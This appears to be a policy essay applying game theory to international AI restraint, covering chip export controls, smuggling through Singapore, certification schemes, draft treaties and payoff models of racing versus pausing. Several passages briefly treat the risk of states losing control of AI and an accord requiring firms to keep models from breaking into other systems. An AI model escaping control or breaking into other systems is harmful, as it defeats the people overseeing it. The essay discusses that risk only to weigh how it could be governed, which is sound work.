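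Buyers of Nvidia's chips benefit from this network effect whether or not they accept AI restraint. Suppose the action in the ten-country example is now restraint. As before, a country that takes the action loses 10, and every country, including that one, gains 3.5. Each country also gains 1 for every other country that uses the same chips. If all ten use Nvidia's chips, each gains 9 from the network whether or not it restrains itself, so a country still does better by 6.5 if it refuses restraint.

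The network effect helps only if the suppliers refuse to sell to unrestrained countries. If those countries have no usable chips of their own, a country that accepts restraint gains 1 for each other country that has done so, and the tipping point is 6.5, the same as with closed ports. If they share a rival make of chip that is just as good, they have a network too, which is largest when few countries have accepted restraint. The tipping point then rises to 7.75, as it did when a trade ban hurt both sides. A rival supplier therefore makes restraint harder to establish even if no country in the agreement buys from it.

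Large AI companies can also escape the network effect more easily than a university laboratory can. Google, for example, trains its models on chips it designs itself. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford to rewrite its software to save a fraction of that money, and a limit on the most capable systems would mainly affect such companies.

### Competing standards

Countries may all want a common standard and still disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose five of the ten countries prefer an American AI system and five prefer a Chinese one. Each country gains 1 for every other country that uses the same system, and another 2 if it uses the one it prefers.

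| Outcome | Countries that prefer the American system | Countries that prefer the Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| All use the American system | 11 | 9 |
| All use the Chinese system | 9 | 11 |
| Each group uses its own | 6 | 6 |

Game theorists call the two-player version the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Here, all ten countries would rather share either system than stay divided. Yet the division can last, because a country that changed sides alone would get 5 instead of 6. A common system would also last, because if all ten used the American one, a country that switched to the Chinese system alone would get 2 instead of 9.

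Two blocs can also last because their members prefer different systems. If each country valued its preferred system at 6 instead of 2, the five that preferred the Chinese system would get 10 by using it together and only 9 by joining everyone on the American one. A country might have a preference that strong if it feared that a foreign government could shut down its computers. An agreement on a single system would then fail even if both sides negotiated well, and they would do better to look for a rule that both systems could meet.

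The United States openly wants the world to use its AI technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data storage to models and applications. BIS (2026) repeated the aim of "promoting the global adoption of American technology" in November, while announcing new restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive also told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

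China offers Huawei's Ascend chips and a large number of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, though they are some months behind the strongest American models. A country can run the Chinese models on Nvidia's chips without joining a Chinese bloc, so the division is less clear than in the example. But developers increasingly adapt the models to Chinese chips too. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a version of its model that ran on Ascend chips from the first day.

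Open weights also reduce what a supplier can withhold. A country outside an agreement could download a strong model instead of training its own, and nobody could take the model back. The country would still need chips to run the model for many users, but far fewer than the developer needed to train a series of such models from scratch.

Competition for customers makes it harder to attach conditions to a sale. Suppose a government would gain 5 by buying American chips and 3 by buying Chinese ones. The American seller can ask for a commitment that reduces the buyer's gain by up to 2, but if it asks for more, the buyer will choose Chinese chips. As Chinese chips improve, the amount of restraint that either side can demand falls. To avoid this, both sides would have to impose the same condition, just as ports avoided losing ships to one another by all requiring ballast tanks.

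A US rule of January 2025 offered advanced chips and models to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, complaining that it burdened American companies and gave dozens of countries second-tier status. The rule made access conditional on protection against theft and diversion, but it did not require buyers to limit the AI systems they built.

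### American export controls in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so its controls offer some evidence of how well suppliers can exclude a large country. The United States both tightened and loosened these controls during 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse |
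| 31 May | BIS confirms that the controls cover companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate |
| 19 November | Licenses become necessary for data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip shipments to five more countries |

The January rule covered the H200 and less advanced chips. The exporter had to certify that American buyers had enough chips and that sales to China would not take factory capacity away from those buyers. The text in the Federal Register also required the buyer to have security procedures and the chips to be independently tested in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at the same time.

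The November rule responded to two ways around the controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia, or an intermediary in Southeast Asia could buy it and send it on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as the five countries where shipments now need licenses. Shipments to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

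These frequent changes make the controls a weaker incentive. A tanker owner in 1980 could expect the ballast rule to last for the life of the ship, but a Chinese company considering H200s in 2026 had to allow for the US government changing the rules before its next order. Congress was considering a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would prohibit sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make the policy more predictable, but it takes longer than 18 months to plan a data center, build it and recover its cost.

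### Smuggling through third countries

Chips have reached China despite the controls. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged China was the destination but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

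Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company took it over. Megaspeed then had no customers or experience in the business, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later raised billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Suppliers did not need a license to ship it the chips because it was, on paper, a Singapore company.

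Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from Nvidia's customers. McGuire suspects that some came from Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States restricts sales to Inspur, but anyone could sell chips to Aivres without a license because the controls did not cover Chinese companies inside the United States. Huang said in his written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

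McGuire complains that Huang would not tell the senators how many chips went to Megaspeed, the most important thing for them to find out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to show whether enforcement is getting better or worse. Even so, 140,000 chips would be enough for four simultaneous training runs at the earlier limit of 10²⁶ operations.

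The tanker rule avoided part of this difficulty because ports applied it to the ship, whoever owned it. Export controls depend on who owns the buyer, and an owner can change a company's legal nationality within days, much as shipowners register their ships in convenient countries. If suppliers made access depend on how a data center used its chips, a shell company would gain less by registering in another country. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and check how they were used.

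Chinese companies would not have paid intermediaries and accepted the legal risk if they could have bought equally good chips at home, so the smuggling does not mean that the controls have failed. The evidence suggests that a ban makes chips more expensive and riskier to buy but does not cut off supply, at least when enforcement depends largely on companies that profit from the sales. A developer can probably still get a few thousand chips, but getting a million will be much harder.

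### Do the controls slow China down?

McGuire and other supporters of the controls argue that computing power is China's main weakness in AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Critics, including Huang before the Nvidia scandal, have argued that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and push Chinese programmers away from CUDA. BIS intended the December 2024 rules both to delay China's AI development and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

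Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each can perform about 800 trillion operations a second, four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations published a forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's total output in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Both figures are projections, but even a large error would leave Huawei well behind Nvidia.

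Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia system had 72. The Huawei system is about 1.7 times as powerful but uses about four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power stations can accept the higher electricity use if it can make enough chips.

China cannot yet make as many AI chips as it wants. Its leading foundry, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which need more steps to print small circuits and so produce fewer good chips. A second bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would also stop ASML from selling China any of the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Memory also limits production, though Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chips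 would use its own high-bandwidth memory.

The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different periods. A chip ban reduces what Chinese developers can train this year, but it also guarantees customers for Huawei, which may reduce China's need for foreign chips in ten years. The Montreal Protocol similarly guaranteed customers for CFC substitutes, but in that case governments wanted the substitutes to succeed.

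It is hard to say how much of Huawei's progress is due to the controls, because China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, seven years before the first broad AI chip controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but Chinese companies would have had much less reason to put up with Huawei's early software if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips. The controls on lithography machines counteract this push toward Huawei, and the case for chip controls is much weaker without them.

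A threat to withhold chips becomes less effective at securing AI restraint as substitutes improve. Suppose that losing access to foreign chips initially does a country 10 units of harm a year, and that this harm shrinks by a fifth each year as the country builds its own industry. After three years it is about 5 units. If accepting restraint does 6.5 units of net harm, the threat would be strong enough at first but not after three years. Suppliers who have already cut a country off have little left to threaten it with and can gain influence over it only by offering to sell again.

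### No entry in return for restraint

American export controls do not offer companies chips in exchange for accepting limits on training. Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* that the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company in Singapore faces the same restriction as one in Shanghai. If a Chinese developer promised never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors check, it would still need a license and could still be refused. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford without limiting what it trains.

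Like the sanctions on Russian oil, the controls therefore give the excluded country no way to comply. A chip ban can still serve American security policy, whose purpose is to keep China behind. But China's response is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could get the chips by accepting a limit that also applied to the United States.

The January 2026 rule shows that the United States is willing to sell AI chips to China on conditions. These conditions protect American supply and security. A future administration could add a limit on training, provided that American companies accepted the same limit, but the current one has no such plan. Chinese officials might also suspect that the United States would change the conditions once China depended on the chips again.

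### Certifying whole countries

*Jurisdictional certification* would offer access to AI chips to any country that regulates AI well enough. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license its own developers, and the organization would check whether the government's rules met the standards and whether the government enforced them.

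Civil aviation works in a similar way. The United Nations aviation agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines. The American aviation regulator makes its own assessments and can bar airlines from flying to the United States if their home country falls short. This gives airlines a reason to want strict regulation at home.

In one version of the AI plan, governments would require licenses for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A small country without the staff to supervise its developers could ask the international organization to do it. Governments of countries with leading developers would inspect those companies themselves, so that foreign officials would not learn the companies' technical secrets.

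Certified countries would then refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and would refuse to import goods if an uncertified country had supplied AI anywhere in the supply chain. The import ban would also put pressure on a country that makes its own chips, because it would still want to sell its AI services and the products that depend on them.

The ban on chip exports looks much more practical than the ban on imports. Customs officers can recognize an AI chip, but they cannot tell by inspecting a car or a medicine which AI model its designers used, just as they could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking products through their supply chains, as is done with certified timber, and accept that software will need new controls. The import ban might work for AI services that customers use directly over the internet,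 but enforcing it for all goods would be very hard when companies everywhere use AI in design and programming.

The most original part of the plan is that each member country would have to write these restrictions into its law as a condition of its own certification. Normally, members have to organize to punish an outsider, and each would rather leave that to others. Under this plan, the punishment would happen by default unless members organized to stop it. Trager and colleagues think this version would be more self-enforcing.

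In the ten-country example, suppose nine countries are certified and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 1. A member that kept trading with the outsider would avoid a loss of 1, but if it lost its certification, it would lose 8 because the other eight members would stop trading with it. It therefore has a strong reason to enforce the ban, even if there is no trade leakage to prevent.

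That reason depends on the other members being willing to decertify it. Each of the eight would lose another trading partner, so they might prefer to overlook the offense. The rule makes this less likely because inaction leaves the penalty in place, but somebody still has to declare that the member has broken the rules. That would be easy with a small country, but if the offender were the United States, the others would lose their main source of chip designs and cloud services. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's departure could set off a cascade and that a small number of large markets might be enough to start one.

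The plan also exempts AI that governments develop for their armed forces and intelligence services. A country could meet the standard and still train a military model without limits. Trager and colleagues defend the exemption as a starting point because military limits would take longer to negotiate. But the exemption would be difficult to contain, because military and civilian AI use the same chips and much of the same software.

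### How draft treaties treat outsiders

Under the MIRI draft, AI chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of refusal. Only members could own or operate chips that might produce superintelligence without supervision. China and the United States would be founding members, each with a veto. Membership would let Chinese companies buy American chips that they cannot buy now.

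The draft treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips, requiring both founders to approve even a sale between members. *Article VI*, a commentary on the draft from the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. A country might join, build a chip industry with other members' help and then leave. The stricter rule would let members benefit from chips while still depending on the agreement.

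This protects the suppliers' influence but gives China less than it wants. China is trying to build its own industry to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and the draft would make that dependence permanent unless Washington agreed otherwise. China's veto would give it some protection against changes to the rules, but would not compel an American company to deliver.

The draft would also make membership less valuable by prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example. A developer could reach that limit with 320 chips in 90 days. Members could still use large numbers of chips to run existing models, which are in high demand. But the stricter the training limit, the less a developer gains from the chips it receives for accepting the limit.

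In a later article about countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes offering access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that non-members' companies could not undercut theirs by spending less on safety. Members have to monitor each country that stays outside, so joining becomes less burdensome as others join, particularly for small countries with little intelligence capacity.

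The draft relies on more than trade. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members must assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others to enforce the prohibition on outsiders, though they need not take such measures themselves. These begin with sanctions and could extend to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters and could face the same measures afterwards. Barrett's treaties work because countries prefer to stay in them, whereas this one would threaten force against a country that tried to develop superintelligence, on the grounds that one success anywhere could kill everyone.

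*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement among countries that would start without either superpower. Members would restrict AI-related exports to non-members and imports of AI services from them, then increase the penalties in steps as a non-member did more dangerous research. The final step short of force would be complete economic isolation. Members would act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against one of them. As more countries joined, staying outside would become more expensive, until even the superpowers did better by joining.

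The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. These thresholds would protect the first countries to sign, but they do not measure what members could withhold. Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada, Australia, India, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia together would meet both thresholds, but none of them makes the most advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Netherlands and South Korea have a much smaller share of the world's output and population, yet they could put far more pressure on an AI developer. MARPOL's condition for taking effect had a similar flaw because it counted merchant fleets instead of ports.

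A threshold based on control of the supply chain would fit the purpose better, but it would make a few countries indispensable and easy to identify. The United States could pressure each one separately, as it threatened to do to supporters of the shipping framework. South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, and the Dutch company ASML needs American parts. These countries could probably resist only if the United States was already divided about racing ahead, or if the other members could compensate them for much of what they stood to lose.

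## Whether a common standard would make AI restraint self-enforcing

Suppose the countries that control the supply of AI chips offered them to every state that accepted AI restraint, on terms that also applied to themselves. Members would build data centers to a common standard, keep training runs under an agreed limit, and trade chips, computing and AI services only with one another. The agreement would be self-enforcing if five premises held:

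1. Adopting the standard gives a state access to something that becomes more valuable as more states adopt it.
2. Members can shut outsiders out at a cost the members are willing to bear.
3. Members can see whether a state is complying.
4. The standard limits the dangerous conduct itself.
5. When all the others restrain themselves, a state values its access more than what it could gain by breaking the limit.

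The ballast standard met all five fairly well. For AI, most of the disagreement is about the fifth, which depends on how much a state would gain by getting ahead of rivals that hold back and how much it would endanger itself by trying.

### A chip agreement among ten states

Ten states each choose between restraint and breaking out, which means building the most capable AI they can. A state that chooses restraint gains 1, plus 1 for every other member. A state that breaks out gains 7.5 whatever the others do. A self-sufficient state, which makes its own chips and sells mostly at home, gains only 0.3 for every other member.

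| Other members | Restraint | Restraint, self-sufficient state | Breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

An ordinary state does better with restraint once seven others have joined. If all ten join, each gets a payoff of 10 and none wants to leave. But a state that starts alone gets a payoff of only 1, so the agreement should take effect only when it has eight members.

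The self-sufficient state stays out even if all the others join, because it would get 3.7 inside and 7.5 outside. The other nine would get 9 each and carry on without it. If two states left, the remaining eight would still carry on, because they would get 8 each. If three left, the remaining seven would get only 7 each, so they would give up too.

The loss of one state could be enough to make the others give up if that state mattered more than the rest. Suppose the United States' membership were worth 3 to each of the others, and every other state's membership 0.75. Each would still get 10 from full membership, but without the United States each would get 7 and give up.

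Even if an AI agreement survives a state's departure, it may not achieve much. If nine fleets out of ten install ballast tanks, they keep most of the oil out of the sea. But nine states that restrain their AI development provide much less protection if the tenth is the one most able to build a dangerous system.

### What members gain from one another

The first premise is doubtful for chips alone, because a few states supply nearly everything an AI developer needs. Once the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands had joined, another thirty countries would add almost nothing to a developer's supply. The value of access would therefore rise in a few large steps rather than a little with each new member.

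Large steps can still create a tipping point, but it would depend on which states joined, not how many. Later members would also bring customers. AI companies pay for chips by selling services, so a company that lost thirty national markets could afford fewer chips. The loss grows with each country that joins, as it did under the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, so the premise is reasonable for an agreement that covers AI services as well as chips.

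### Whether suppliers would refuse a sale

Suppose a member can earn 0.5 by selling chips to an outsider, and the sale does 0.2 of harm to each of the nine members by helping the outsider build a dangerous system. The seller gains 0.3 overall, while the members as a group lose 1.3. The members again face a cooperation dilemma, this time about whether to sell.

This dilemma is easier to manage than most because few states have advanced chips to sell. A supplier that expects a sale to bring it more harm than profit will refuse, and if no one else can fill the order, its refusal will keep the buyer from getting the chips. Trager and colleagues' rule, under which a member loses its own access if it supplies outsiders, would give the other suppliers a further reason to refuse.

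The United States has given up large sales to China since 2022, so at least one big supplier is willing to lose revenue to keep an outsider out. It is unknown whether the United States would also give up revenue to enforce a limit that applied to American companies.

### How long a breach could stay hidden

A member that secretly breaks the limit also keeps its access. In the full agreement among ten, it would get 9 from the other members and 7.5 from breaking out, a total of 16.5 instead of 10. If the others discovered the breach and shut it out, it would get 7.5. If these are yearly payoffs, the member gains 6.5 for each year it cheats undetected and loses 2.5 for each year of exclusion, so it takes 2.6 years of exclusion to cancel one year of undetected cheating. The rise in CFC-11 emissions went unnoticed for about six years, and a breach that long would take almost sixteen years of exclusion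 to offset.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study delay in a model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does, and racing means going as fast as possible.

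In one version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies have more capable models internally than they have released. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough, but at high levels it can last with any delay, because a firm that cheats puts its own future at risk. With a delay, however, both firms may also end up racing at every level of danger.

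This model leaves out an advantage for inspectors, who can use satellites to spot the construction of a new data center long before a forbidden training run begins there. They get no such warning when a state misuses a data center it has already declared. The premise is more plausible for very large runs at new sites than for smaller runs on existing chips.

### Adopting the standard and racing anyway

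A state could adopt location checks and attestation, the standards closest to general use, and still train whatever it liked.

Suppose ten states can each adopt such a standard. Adopting it lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 but raises it by 1 for each other state that adopts. Racing raises a state's own payoff by 6.5 but makes everyone less safe, which lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 1.

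| What all ten states do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Adopt the standard and hold back | 8.5 |
| Adopt the standard and race | 6 |

Adoption is easy because a state benefits from it as soon as one other state has adopted. But each adopter still gains 6.5 by racing, and it keeps its access because the standard does not forbid racing. All ten states adopt the standard, race, and end up with 6 instead of 8.5, so full adoption does not show that the agreement has succeeded.

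*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models choose in strategic situations, uses the same distinction, classing races to build more capable AI as prisoners' dilemmas and standard-setting as coordination games. These categories only sort test questions, so they are not evidence about how governments behave. States that shared a chip standard could easily be in both games at once, as a company already is when it installs Nvidia's location software in order to buy chips.

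Supporters of chip standards could reply that verification has to come first, because states will not accept a limit that nobody can check. Once the equipment is in place, states can add the limit through a software update. That is a good argument for starting with location checks, but a state that joined for market access would have no reason to accept the update unless its access depended on it. An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule, so that a majority could impose the limit on all members, though some states would then be more reluctant to join.

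### The lead over rivals that hold back

The first example assumed that breaking out was worth 7.5 no matter how many others held back, but for AI its value probably rises with that number. A state racing against nine others may only keep up with them, whereas if the nine hold back, the same effort puts it ahead of them all, with whatever military and commercial advantages that brings. Suppose instead that breaking out is worth 2, plus 1.1 for every other state that holds back.

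| Other members | Restraint | Breaking out | Gain from breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 11.9 | 1.9 |

Breaking out is now better at every level of membership, so the states are in a cooperation dilemma again. All ten break out and get 2 each, although each could have had 10. Access to the other members is worth as much as it was in the first example. But each new member adds 1 to the value of staying and 1.1 to the value of breaking out, so recruiting more members increases the temptation to break out. By contrast, a tanker owner who left out the ballast tanks saved about the same amount however many others installed them.

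The result is sensitive to the size of the lead. If each restrained rival added 0.8 to the value of breaking out instead of 1.1, restraint would be the better choice once six others had joined. At 0.9, eleven others would have to join, but there are only nine.

The lead might be worth less than governments assume, because rivals copy new methods within months and the states left behind benefit from some of the leader's discoveries. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a state that got ahead could use its best systems to move further ahead. No treaty has had to deal with a similar effect, and the tanker and ozone cases are little help in estimating its size.

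### Fear of losing control

A state that abandons restraint may also endanger itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back.

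*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets something in between. If that amount were 2, a country would do better by holding back whenever it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. This conclusion depends on valuing a successful solo race at 3 rather than, say, 6, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement over how much such a race is worth.

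The ten-state example shows how fear of losing control of AI could outweigh the benefit of a lead. Suppose each state that breaks out has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would cost every state 12. If the other nine hold back, a state that breaks out faces an expected loss of 2.4 from this risk. That exceeds the 1.9 it would otherwise gain, so it holds back too.

If nine of the ten states are breaking out, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them loses control. The tenth state would add less than 3 percentage points to that risk by breaking out too. The added risk lowers its payoff by only 0.3, while breaking out raises it by 1, so it breaks out. But a state does better by holding back once eight others are doing so, which makes this a coordination game.

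| Cost of a disaster to each state | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 9.5 | Only a race |
| 9.5 to about 37 | Either a race or restraint |
| Above about 37 | Only restraint |

Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same three ranges. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria.

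With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because a firm would give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, but say pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

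*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause in developing superintelligence. The first to develop it wins, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both states if the winner raced and none if it paused. The cost of catastrophe is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give limits of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9, and either outcome can last in between. If winning brings only 70 percent of that advantage, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

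The two states' incentives differ when one is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. The leader pauses, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe costs more than about 1. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those two costs, the leader pauses while the follower races, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. An access rule would be most useful in this range, because the threat of losing access might deter the follower when the fear of catastrophe does not.

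In this model, states that pause still develop superintelligence, but more slowly and without risk, and one of them still wins. A moratorium under which nobody wins would be harder to sustain if states want to win.

Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder with more than two players, and the ten-state example is consistent with this. With twenty states instead of ten, a lead over nineteen restrained rivals would be worth 2.9 more than restraint, so a fear that lowers each state's payoff by 2.4 would no longer hold them back.

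Fear of losing control of AI and the threat of losing trade access can together deter a state from breaking out. Suppose each of the ten states would lose 8 instead of 12 if control were lost. A state that broke out would then lose 1.6 from the added danger but gain 1.9. A further loss of 0.4 in trade would be enough to keep it in the agreement. A chip agreement might therefore work even if its access rule were too weak on its own, provided that governments were already worried about losing control.

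Restraint would last only if all ten, or nearly all, were worried about the danger. If a disaster meant a loss of 12 and one of the ten did not believe in the danger, that one would abandon restraint and the other nine would only just maintain it. If two did not believe in the danger, the other eight would abandon restraint too.

### Who expects a race and who expects restraint

The American government has mostly acted as though it were in a race worth winning. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July 2025 plan treats winning as an economic and national security imperative. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down proposals for safety cooperation in early October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

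Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote in October 2025 that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a fair objection to the United States stopping alone, but it does not apply to an agreement that takes effect only when China has joined, unless China could cheat undetected.

Other researchers expect danger to push states toward racing as well as toward restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that uncertainty about the balance of power, and each state's fear that a rival will overtake it, could set off an intense arms race in which humanity loses control of AI altogether. A 2026 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has "prisoner's dilemma" in its title, but Roussel and colleagues say its model covers both that game and the trust dilemma.

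Company leaders have begun to speak in favor of restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A limit on new training runs would help whoever had the best model when it began, which is one reason a country that is behind, such as China, might refuse it.

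These camps could all accept the same model and disagree only about how much a lead is worth, how likely a racing state is to lose control, and whether other governments see the danger too. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it. They cite expert statements and polls from 2023 onward, that year's Bletchley summit, and the AI safety institutes that several countries then set up. But most of the polling is American, and the summit and institutes came before the 2025 plan to win the race. A government can also set up a safety institute and keep racing. It would give better evidence of fear by giving up something valuable, such as a planned training run, before it knew whether its rivals would do the same.

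### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check these controls, an independent auditor or evaluator should test them, and a board committee should oversee the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

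Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The reported terms contain no access rule, so a company that ignores the accord, or never signed it, can buy the same chips and sell to the same customers. The accord also does not limit how capable a model may be.

The president called the accord morally binding, and its text allows for later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

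Nvidia, one of the signatories, could strengthen the accord by selling chips only to developers that had passed an outside audit. Most companies would then need the audit to stay in business. Google makes its own chips and could manage without Nvidia, but it has signed the accord anyway. The reported terms do not commit Nvidia to any such condition, and it would lose sales by imposing one. Because the audit would cover safety controls, a company could also pass it while developing as fast as it liked.

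Britain's proposal is for governments. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
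- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails would restrict trade with a country that refused to take part. Keeping AI away from bad actors might lead to some controls on access, but the proposal does not make access depend on accepting the other guardrails.

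Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has to deal with American reservations and Chinese ambitions. The G20 is an awkward place to create an access rule because it works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block a rule aimed at itself. But the G20 also includes South Korea, Japan and the European Union, so most of the chip supply chain apart from Taiwan would be represented at the talks.

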